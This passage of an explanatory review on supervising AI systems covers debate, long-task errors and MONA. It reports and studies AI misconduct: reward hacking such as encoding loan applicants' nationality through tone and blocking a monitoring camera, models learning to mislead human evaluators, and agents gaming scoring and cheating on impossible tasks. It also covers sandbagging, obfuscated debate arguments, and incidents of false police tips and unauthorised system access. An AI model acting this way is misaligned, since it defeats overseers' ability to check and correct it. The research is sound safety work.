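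Judges can also have strong prior opinions. Those in the human story debates had almost none, because the stories were fictional. Judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) were more likely to have a view already, and the human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. Debate still beat consultancy for every type of judge tested, human or model, so prior opinions don't necessarily cancel its benefit.

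### Counting the errors that get through

Overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of help when the model is usually right. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly. A supervisor who approves every answer is right 95 times but catches none of the five errors, while one who catches three errors and wrongly rejects six correct answers is right only 92 times. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in a review of 106 experiments that Recchia and colleagues discuss, found that when an AI system was better than the people working with it, the people and the system together usually did worse than the system alone. Some of those people may still have caught some of the system's errors.

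Which supervisor is better depends on how the verdicts are used. If they serve as rewards in training, Elasky and colleagues consider approving a wrong answer worse than rejecting a right one, because the first teaches the student that flawed work is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. By that standard, presenting both sides looks more useful than it does when judged by overall accuracy. In the tests by Kenton and colleagues, debate had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy over a consultant that chose its own answer, but judges did better with debate when the model was wrong. They did worse with debate when the model was right, though this drop didn't appear in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment.

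A developer can test this before relying on a method. Elasky and colleagues suggest using tasks with known answers to see whether the critic spots errors better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. With human judges, it would also be worth comparing those who see the model's answer immediately with those who first commit to their own, and reporting separately how each group does when the model is wrong. If the model is right 95% of the time, this takes many questions, because 1,000 would include only about 50 errors.

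## Why are long tasks harder to supervise?

A critic can sometimes turn a dispute about code into something the shop owner can observe, such as an order that disappears. But a program that takes a model several days to write may contain thousands of decisions, and nobody will dispute most of them.

Long tasks are harder to supervise for four reasons. There are more places to make a mistake. The result may arrive long after the work is done, or never. When it arrives, it is hard to tell which steps made it good or bad. And there may be more material than the supervisor can read. These problems don't always occur together. One line of medical advice can take years to prove wrong, while a good set of tests can check thousands of lines of code in a minute.

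### How small misses add up

Suppose that 10% of the steps in a task contain a flaw and the owner misses one flaw in ten. Each step then has a 1% chance of letting a flaw through. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one flaw gets through in $n$ steps is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If each step independently has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that the supervisor misses, the chance of at least one missed flaw is 10% for a task of 10 steps, 63% for 100 steps and 95% for 300. To get the chance for 100 steps down to 5%, the supervisor could miss only about one flaw in every 2,000 steps.

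Real misses are correlated. An owner who doesn't understand databases will miss one database mistake after another, and a tired one may miss several flaws in a row. A wrong assumption in step 3 can also spoil the next 97 steps, even if each follows correctly from the one before.

Suppose the owner catches every flaw in most tasks but none in the tenth of tasks that involve databases. The owner still misses one flaw in ten overall, but only about 10% of tasks contain a missed flaw, compared with 63% if misses are random. However, clustered misses are harder to remove with more reviews. If misses are random, a second review lowers the share of affected tasks to about 10%, and a third lowers it to 1%. If the owner can't recognise database flaws at all, the share stays at 10% after any number of reviews.

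The student also has more chances to fall short on a long task. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test built from multi-week projects, each with thousands of emails, chat messages and other files. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the test, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. A model could score this low and still meet most of the criteria. If a project had 20 independent criteria and the model met each of them 84% of the time, it would meet all 20 on about 3% of projects.

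### Mistakes found months later

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the wrongful submission of a sensitive form among several kinds of unintended action, and describes the impact of the cases found so far as minimal.

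The form submission case shows how long a single bad action can go unnoticed among many harmless ones, although submitting a form is not a long task. Until someone notices, training can't penalise the action, and the model may repeat it.

Long tasks can produce an enormous amount of material to check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff found only in August, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

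Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to spend one minute on each flagged transcript. Automated review is the only realistic option at this scale, but a reviewer from the same family of models may share the blind spots of the model it reviews. The wider search found no other incident of similar severity, but how reassuring that is depends on how well Claude can recognise such incidents.

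### Judging the outcome or the steps

A supervisor can judge a long task by its final result (outcome supervision) or by each of its steps (step supervision).

Suppose a model makes 100 changes to the shop's program, and a month later the owner compares the recorded stock with what is on the shelves. If the numbers match, outcome supervision rewards all 100 changes, including any whose harm the count didn't reveal. If they don't match, it penalises all 100, though 99 may have been fine. Over many tasks, harmful changes should appear more often in the failures, so training can gradually discourage them. But this requires many finished tasks, and long tasks are slow and expensive to finish. The stock count also misses other kinds of harm, such as customer details left unprotected. The count's great advantage is that the owner doesn't need to understand how the program works.

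With step supervision, the owner judges each change separately, so feedback comes earlier and applies to a specific change. But the owner has to understand each change, and may reject a good one that looks strange. The owner may also approve changes that are harmful only in combination. Suppose one change stores new orders in a temporary file to make saving faster, and another, made days later, empties the temporary files every night to free up space. Each change is sensible on its own, but together they delete orders.

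### Plans in which no single step looks wrong

The two changes in that example combine badly by accident, but training can also teach a model such combinations if they raise its reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. The paper calls reward hacking multi-step when at least two of the steps are necessary for the high reward, so that no single step is enough.

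Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each step with the rewards that follow it. Leaving out the usual discount for distant rewards, it trains the model to choose the action at step $i$ that maximises

$$r_i + \mathbb{E}[r_{i+1} + r_{i+2} + \dots + r_T]$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for that step and $T$ is the last step. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", instead maximises

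$$r_i^I + r_i^A$$

Here $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward. The approval, $r_i^A$, is the supervisor's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what happens. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the supervisor.

In the first of three experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. If thorough and simple tests both score 0.9, but the code then scores 0.5 with thorough tests and 1 with simple ones, ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two scores. Thorough tests get 1.4 and simple ones get 1.9, so the model learns to write simple tests. MONA gives both kinds of test only their own score of 0.9, so training doesn't favor simple ones.

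This is roughly what happened. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Training with MONA led to a lower measured reward but better code. Both methods used the same scores for each step, so judging each step didn't prevent the problem when training still credited early steps with later rewards.

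The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. Another model penalised any mention of nationality. In this data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time.

The ordinarily trained model scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality, yet it rarely triggered a penalty. It had learned to convey nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

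The third experiment was a simple grid world in which the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box, then push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to look. An agent trained with MONA to look only at the current step didn't learn to block the camera, while one trained to look further ahead did. But when they made the approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task at all.

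These experiments show that the mechanism can occur, but not how often it does. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers told the coding model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

A model trained with MONA would also be unlikely to learn good actions that no supervisor would approve in advance. One example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as writing code that just lists the answers the tests expect, so the supervisor has to divide the task into steps small enough to judge reliably.

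The supervisor also can't base the approval on results. When the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each loan application and used the outcome as the approval, the trained model went back to encoding nationality. MONA therefore depends on the supervisor's foresight, which is likely to be worst on long, unfamiliar tasks. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, where they preferred better monitoring, but they think it may become necessary once models can regularly evade their monitors.

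### When passing the tests is not enough

Many developers judge software by automatic tests, a form of outcome supervision that takes little effort. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared such tests with careful review in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each.

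The model's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none that the projects could have accepted as written. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. One of these still had a fault in its main function, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original tasks had taken.

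METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which four maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected about half of the model-written changes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the reviewers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted. Some rejections were about style, but others were for changes that didn't solve the problem or broke other code. METR expects that better prompting and a chance to respond to feedback would fix many of these faults.

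The models in both comparisons are now old, but quick measures and careful ones still give different results. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the standard it expects of employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round with six models and 11 tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a November round met the standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

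A developer who looked only at the index would have thought the two models equally good at this work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) attributes the difference partly to the fact that many benchmarks include only tasks that are easy to grade. The 17-point gap may not hold for other kinds of work, though, and with as few tasks as in October, large differences on two or three could produce it. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, so asking them to grade themselves would not be a good substitute for grading by hand.

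### Length or difficulty?

Few studies vary the length of a task while holding its difficulty fixed, so the evidence that length itself makes supervision fail is thinner than the evidence for the other features. For example, reviewers rejected every submission in METR's earlier comparison but only about half of the passing changes in its later one. The later tasks were much shorter, with human solutions averaging about 17 lines, compared with more than 500. But they were also much easier, and the models and reviewers were different.

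The camera experiment comes closer to a direct test, because the task stayed the same while the training took more future steps into account. But it varied the training method rather than the length of the task, and it didn't involve a language model. A more direct test would put the same flaw into programs of different lengths and measure how often the same supervisors find it. Researchers could also join several unrelated tasks of equal difficulty and compare students that get one verdict for the whole series with students that get a verdict for each task.

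### Steering a long task through small decisions

A supervisor can also step in before the work begins, when a misunderstanding is still easy to correct. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with requirements documents, which describe what a website should do before anyone builds it. The system splits the document into a tree of topics. For each topic, the user chooses between a few options, ranks them, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The system then uses the answers to revise the remaining questions. Once it has covered every topic, a model writes the document.

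The researchers tested the system on 37 cases based on real websites. For each site, language models wrote a detailed requirements document to represent what the user really wanted. DeepSeek-R1 played a non-expert user who had these requirements in mind but started with only a brief request. The table shows the percentage of these requirements that the finished document met, as judged by another model. The coding tools wrote the finished document from the request without asking questions.

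| Model writing the document | Coding tool | Free conversation | Guided questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1 | 50.3 | 67.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7 | 56.5 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4 | 35.9 | 55.4 |

Guided questions did best with all three models, but the size of the benefit varied. The headline improvement of 54% is for Gemini over free conversation, and the improvement over Gemini's coding tool was 19%. Claude gained only two percentage points over its own tool. The 54% also depends on how one combines the scores for the five parts of the document, since a simple average gives 31%. The benefit carried over to finished websites when Claude Opus 4.5 built them from the documents. According to a model judge, the share of requirements the sites met rose from 34% without questions to 66% with them.

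The user's answers can also train the system to ask better questions. Penalising it for questions that the simulated user didn't care about raised the score from 61.6% to 62.9% when GPT-5 wrote the documents. Adding rewards based on the correct requirements raised the score to 65.9%. Non-expert feedback alone therefore produced a small improvement, but expert judgement contributed more.

Only one real non-expert tried the system, on ten cases, and the documents improved as that person answered more questions. The simulated user chose the same answers as people 68% of the time, close to the 72% agreement between people. But the simulated user could consult a complete list of requirements, while a real shop owner may never have considered what should happen when two people save at the same time. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the system may build on an early misunderstanding in every later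 question. Even with a perfect requirements document, someone still has to check that the program meets the requirements.

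## What changes when the student gains by misleading its supervisor?

Checking finished work is harder when the student can gain more by getting past the check than by doing the work. The degree of intent can vary widely. Training can favour outputs that the supervisor mistakenly approves, even if nothing in the student registers that they are wrong. A student can also work out how its work is scored and pursue the score instead of the task. And a student might deliberately hide its abilities or aims. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, and they need different remedies.

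### When a higher score means worse work

Optimization pressure is how hard training pushes a student towards whatever its supervisor rates highly. Human ratings are expensive, so developers who use RLHF usually train a reward model to predict them, then train the student to raise the predicted rating. The predicted rating is only a proxy for what people want. If training pushes too hard, that rating can keep rising while the student's work gets worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

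Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Instead of paying people for an enormous number of ratings, they used a large reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against one of these smaller models and tracked the true reward.

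They used two methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both methods, the researchers measured how far the probabilities of different answers had moved from those of the original model, using a quantity called the KL divergence. With $d$ as its square root, the true reward closely followed

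$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in true reward over the original model. The constant $\alpha$ describes how much each step away from the original model would help if the proxy stayed reliable, and $\beta$ describes how quickly that benefit shrinks. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

In best-of-$n$ sampling with made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, choosing the best of 10 answers raises the true reward by 0.83, and choosing the best of 150 raises it by 1, the peak. Choosing the best of 60,000 raises it by only 0.66, even though the chosen answer has a higher proxy score. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then held up in a test with up to 60,000.

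Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they could withstand more pressure. More training data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later derived a law that includes the amount of preference data. The law closely fits the paper's experiments, in which reward models of up to 4 billion parameters learned from a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

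Gao and colleagues found that a more capable student did not overoptimize more. They compared students with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the original model for both. The larger student gained less from training, but it had started out better. This is mildly encouraging for wider gaps in ability, but they tested only two sizes, and they warn that their formulas may break down for models capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model.

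Training the student directly on people's choices between answers removes the need for a separate reward model, but the problem remains. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits such methods. Collecting fresh ratings during training should help more. If developers train a new reward model for each of $k$ equal rounds, the formula predicts an extra true reward of $\beta d \log k$, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same across rounds.

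### Why errors stop averaging out

Random errors in a fixed set of labels do little harm, because they average out over many examples. Something similar holds for a noisy reward model. Suppose its score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is then

$$s \times \frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

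If the variance is 4 for quality and 1 for noise, each extra point of score brings an average of 0.8 points of quality. High-scoring answers therefore tend to be somewhat worse than their scores, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Noise of this kind can't explain why the true reward fell in the experiments. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may always have been better in its training data, so it keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

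The averaging fails when a student can steer its work towards its supervisor's errors, as with the automatic checker that accepted any wrong answer containing a certain keyword. Suppose the shop owner's model could write 100 different programs for a task, and 20 of them work. The owner approves all 20 and 4 of the 80 that don't work, so the owner is right about 96 of the 100. Training for approval steers the model away from the 76 programs the owner rejects. If it then writes the other 24 equally often, 4 in 24, or 17%, of its programs won't work. If the four faulty programs are easier to write, training may lead the model to write only those, and the owner will approve every program even though none of them work.

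Asking the owner for more verdicts won't fix this, because the owner approves the same four programs every time. Adversarial incentives undo the averaging only when the errors repeat like this and the student can find them, but even a very accurate supervisor may have a few such errors.

Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AI agents to be harder to review than research by people. Both contain mistakes, but training on human approval removes the ones reviewers notice, so those that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. People also write to please reviewers, though probably under less pressure. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it applies most strongly to fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

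### Do wrong answers become more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with human supervisors. They trained one model to answer questions about the QuALITY stories and argue for its answer, and another to solve programming problems. People then judged work that each model had produced before and after this training, without knowing which version it came from. For the stories, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per problem and could run their own tests.

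The researchers trained the story model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

Training raised people's approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved the work. The table shows the percentage of people's verdicts that were wrong and the percentage of wrong outputs they approved. The second percentage covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

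| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialised reward model | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of those tests, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained model's code was also harder to read. On the stories, the original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently and made up more plausible evidence.

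However, the story results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the stories, so they could not check whether an answer was right. The student saw only the beginning of each story, which was not enough to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. It therefore had little room to become more accurate, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

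Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model after fixing these problems and switching to a newer language model that could fit the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, instead of staying around 50% as in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from having the full story. They did not test the specialised reward model or repeat the human evaluations.

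The original researchers told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, since human judges in an earlier debate experiment couldn't read the whole story either. But those judges could see verified quotations. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on approval can reward misleading people, and they note that this has happened in production systems trained on users' feedback. They object that this experiment provides little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary training.

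The human error rates still show that people can be misled in this way. But they apply to a student that mostly could not find the right answer and a reward model that could not recognise one. When both had access to the story, giving the right answer was apparently the easier way to earn a high score. The programming result is less in doubt. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged denser programs, but nobody has rerun it with these flaws fixed.

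A tool that detects deliberately planted faults may also miss this kind of error. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that a linear probe did not do much better than guessing on their own programming model, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. One possible reason is that the planted fault comes with an internal signal that the model is misbehaving, which a model that has drifted towards convincing mistakes may lack.

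### Pursuing the score instead of the task

A student can also mislead its supervisor more directly, by exploiting the scoring system. Besides picking lucky random seeds, the Claude agents studied by Wen, Qiu and colleagues exploited patterns in the data. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. In programming, they sorted solutions by which model seemed to have written them, because some models were right more often. Limiting how often the agents could submit predictions for scoring suppressed cheating only when the limit was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully.

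In August 2026, METR found that agents that had broken out of a cybersecurity evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

Developers test for this behaviour by giving models impossible coding tasks. Any apparent success must be a cheat, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work. Besides the 45% rate of attempted cheating for Claude Opus 4.7, Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task in 29% of samples.

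Several later figures are lower. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports a cheating rate of 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview, or 20% when the instructions forbade cheating. It attributes the 45% figure to Opus 4.6, so either two models had the same score or one source names the wrong model. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for dishonest summaries of coding work, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes OpenAI's figures for models exceeding their assigned scope on difficult or impossible tasks.

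| Behaviour tested | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| Dishonest summaries of coding work | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Claude Fable 5: 4.6% |
| Going beyond the assigned scope | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48.2% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.0% |

These are large improvements in two of the three rows, and they suggest that developers can train models out of cheating they know how to detect. The implications for cheating that developers can't detect are less clear. If developers use a test to choose between training methods, they can also end up selecting for good scores on that test rather than for less cheating. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses cases in which the model reasons about how it will be graded, and cautions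 that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### When the student does badly on purpose

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, has the opposite warning sign to overoptimization. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* points out that an overoptimized model scores too well on some measure, while a sandbagging model does badly on purpose. A supervisor who can recognise good work could train against sandbagging by rewarding that work, but a weak supervisor may not know that the student could do better.

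Behaviour that varies with what the supervisor knows need not be deliberate, though. Researchers at Renmin University of China studied such a case in *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024). They gave students goals that could conflict, such as being helpful and being harmless, and had a weaker model supervise one of those goals. Students sometimes behaved as intended on cases the supervisor understood but misbehaved on cases only the student understood. This became more common as the gap in ability widened.

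The paper calls this deception, but the result doesn't show that the student intends to mislead. If two goals conflict and the supervisor's labels enforce one of them only where the supervisor knows the answer, the student may learn to give up that goal everywhere else, which is just as bad for the supervisor as intentional deception.

Few natural examples of models hiding an ability are known, so researchers build their own. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. For tasks with long written answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations.

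Weak demonstrations helped only partly. When the model learned from Llama 7B's demonstrations, it surpassed Llama 7B but often stayed far below its full ability, no matter how many it saw. This is probably ordinary weak-to-strong generalization. A developer who stopped there would see that the student had beaten its supervisor and might not suspect that it could do much better.

Without good demonstrations, a developer can use reinforcement learning, but it can only reward good work that the student produces. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning recovered most of the student's hidden programming ability if its initial attempts were good enough. It did worse in mathematics, where the student had learned to imitate a model that was very bad at the subject. The rewards in these experiments were always correct, which a weak supervisor can't guarantee.

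Suppose a student hides its ability by answering correctly only once in every 10,000 attempts. In 32,000 training attempts, the number used in one of their methods, it gives about 3 right answers. A supervisor who wrongly approves 1% of wrong answers will approve about 320 of them, so about 99% of the approved answers are wrong and there is almost nothing useful to learn from. The same error rate would be harmless with an ordinary student, which shows its ability more often.

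Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether people could tell which models were underperforming. One team prepared five models, some of which hid an ability, and another team had to identify which ones. The second team read transcripts, varied the prompts and used probes, but classified only one of the five models correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

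Removing the underperformance was much easier than detecting it. Training on one correct demonstration of the task fully restored every sandbagging model's performance. But it sometimes also improved the honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity may not matter to a developer who just wants good work.

More importantly, the demonstration had to come from the right task. Taylor and colleagues found that training on tasks where a model was not underperforming had no useful effect. Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations from one subject could restore hidden ability in others, but that demonstrations from outside the affected subjects were not very effective. Easy-to-hard generalization might therefore fail if a student underperforms only on hard problems. Correct labels for easy problems would reward the student for work it was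 already doing well, and the developer would have no correct labels for the hard ones.

More recent results fit this pattern. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that kept underperforming throughout reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored their abilities. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that adjusting a model's activations, without changing its weights, can recover hidden abilities as effectively as fine-tuning, at least on multiple-choice questions and for some coding models. All these models underperformed because researchers had trained them to. Taylor and colleagues warn that models that underperform for their own reasons may be harder to correct.

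### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A second AI system could expose a misleading student, as in debate, if it can find the flaw in the student's argument. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater could prevent this with what they called an obfuscated argument. The debater breaks a simple false claim into many difficult subclaims. Both sides may know that at least one subclaim is false, but neither can work out which.

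Suppose there are 100 subclaims and exactly one is false. In the original form of recursive debate, the opponent picks one to challenge, and the debate continues on that smaller question until a person can judge it. An opponent who has to guess will pick the false subclaim 1% of the time, so the dishonest debater wins 99% of these debates. The judge can't solve this by siding with anyone who insists there is a hidden flaw, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. Obfuscation also arose in early debate experiments without anyone designing it, so it may naturally result from rewarding debaters for winning.

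*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different rules. One debater, the prover, presents the subclaims. The other, the estimator, only gives each subclaim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then has to choose a probability it considers wrong and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

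In the example, the estimator can give every subclaim a 99% probability of being true. The prover can't show that any of these probabilities is wrong, because it doesn't know where the flaw is either. The probabilities don't support the original claim, which needs all 100 subclaims to be true, so the prover loses. If exactly one subclaim is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, every subclaim has a 99% chance of being true, but the original claim is certainly false.

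The drawback is that some correct arguments lose too. An honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Suppose the shop owner's program comes with 100 tests, and any 60 reliable ones are enough to show that it works. The argument then fails only if at least 41 tests are unreliable. If each test is 99% likely to be reliable, the expected number of unreliable tests is 1, so the chance of at least 41 is at most 1 in 41, or about 2.4%, even if their faults are related. The argument would not be stable if it needed all 100 tests, because small doubts about each one could add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

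Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can always win if it has a stable argument made of solvable subproblems. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable, using not much more compute than the prover. So when no stable argument exists, the method rejects a true claim instead of accepting a false one. A 2026 revision corrects an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability.

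These are theorems about ideal play, and training may not produce debaters that play this way. It is also unclear how many real questions have stable arguments, because a proof or a program may depend on every one of its steps. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing debate methods can reliably combine many uncertain judgements whose errors are related, as assessing the safety of an AI system requires. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that debaters who argue honestly might still pass on information they shouldn't.

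The guarantees also assume that the human judge answers the smallest questions correctly. If the judge makes repeatable mistakes on some of those questions, a dishonest prover has a reason to steer the debate towards them, since the rules let it choose which subclaim to pursue.

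## How far do today's experiments predict what happens as the gap widens?

In almost every experiment described so far, someone knows the right answers, and the supervisor is usually a small model or a person with little time. Developers most want to know how well people can supervise systems that outperform every expert. Some differences between these cases make current results too optimistic as predictions, and others make them too pessimistic.

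### What the students know

Language models learn a lot about people in pretraining, so a superhuman model will probably copy human mistakes more easily than the students in these experiments copied a small model's. The results are therefore probably too optimistic, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge.

The test that put the supervisor's verdict in the prompt errs in the other direction, because it gave the student every label exactly and no student will predict its human raters that well. A better test would train the student on varying amounts of its supervisor's work on other tasks, then measure how recovery changes as the student gets better at predicting the supervisor.

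Pretraining also makes the results too optimistic, because the training text already includes examples of human-level performance on most of the language tasks. People have written no examples of superhuman performance, so a model may have to develop superhuman knowledge without them, and that knowledge may be harder to elicit.

The image experiment with AlexNet as the supervisor partly addresses this worry. Both students were pretrained with DINO, which uses photographs without labels. The smaller student still had a PGR of 0.58 and the larger one 0.42, so a student can beat its supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining.

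This answers the question only in part, because objects in photographs may form natural groups that a model can find without help, while sound arguments and safe plans may not be as easy to distinguish from unsound and unsafe ones. Of the two students, the stronger recovered a smaller share of its performance gap, but two students are too few to establish a trend.

### What the supervisors can do

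Using small models in place of people biases the results in both directions. It understates what human supervisors can do, because a person who doubts a label can look something up, run the program, ask a colleague or decline to answer, while the small models just gave their predictions. Experiments also understate what a developer can do, because they tend to test one remedy at a time and a developer can combine several and spend days on an important question.

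But Burns and colleagues usually made their small supervisors by fine-tuning them on correct labels for the task, an advantage that human supervisors of superhuman systems will lack. Nobody has correct labels for a task that no person can do, so human supervisors will have to apply what they learned from easier work. The experiments with unfamiliar images suggest that this can remove most of the student's gain.

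Burns and colleagues also used correct answers to choose their methods, checking students' answers against them many times during development. They limited the resulting bias by setting aside their largest model and about half of the language datasets throughout the project. Many later projects have been less strict, and the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that a high score on small models guarantees little. Datasets with balanced, clear-cut questions also make methods look better than they are.

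### Weak opponents

In a standard weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor labels a fixed set of examples once, so the student can't try thousands of answers and learn which mistakes the supervisor will approve. The results are therefore too optimistic for any system trained by reinforcement learning on its supervisor's judgement.

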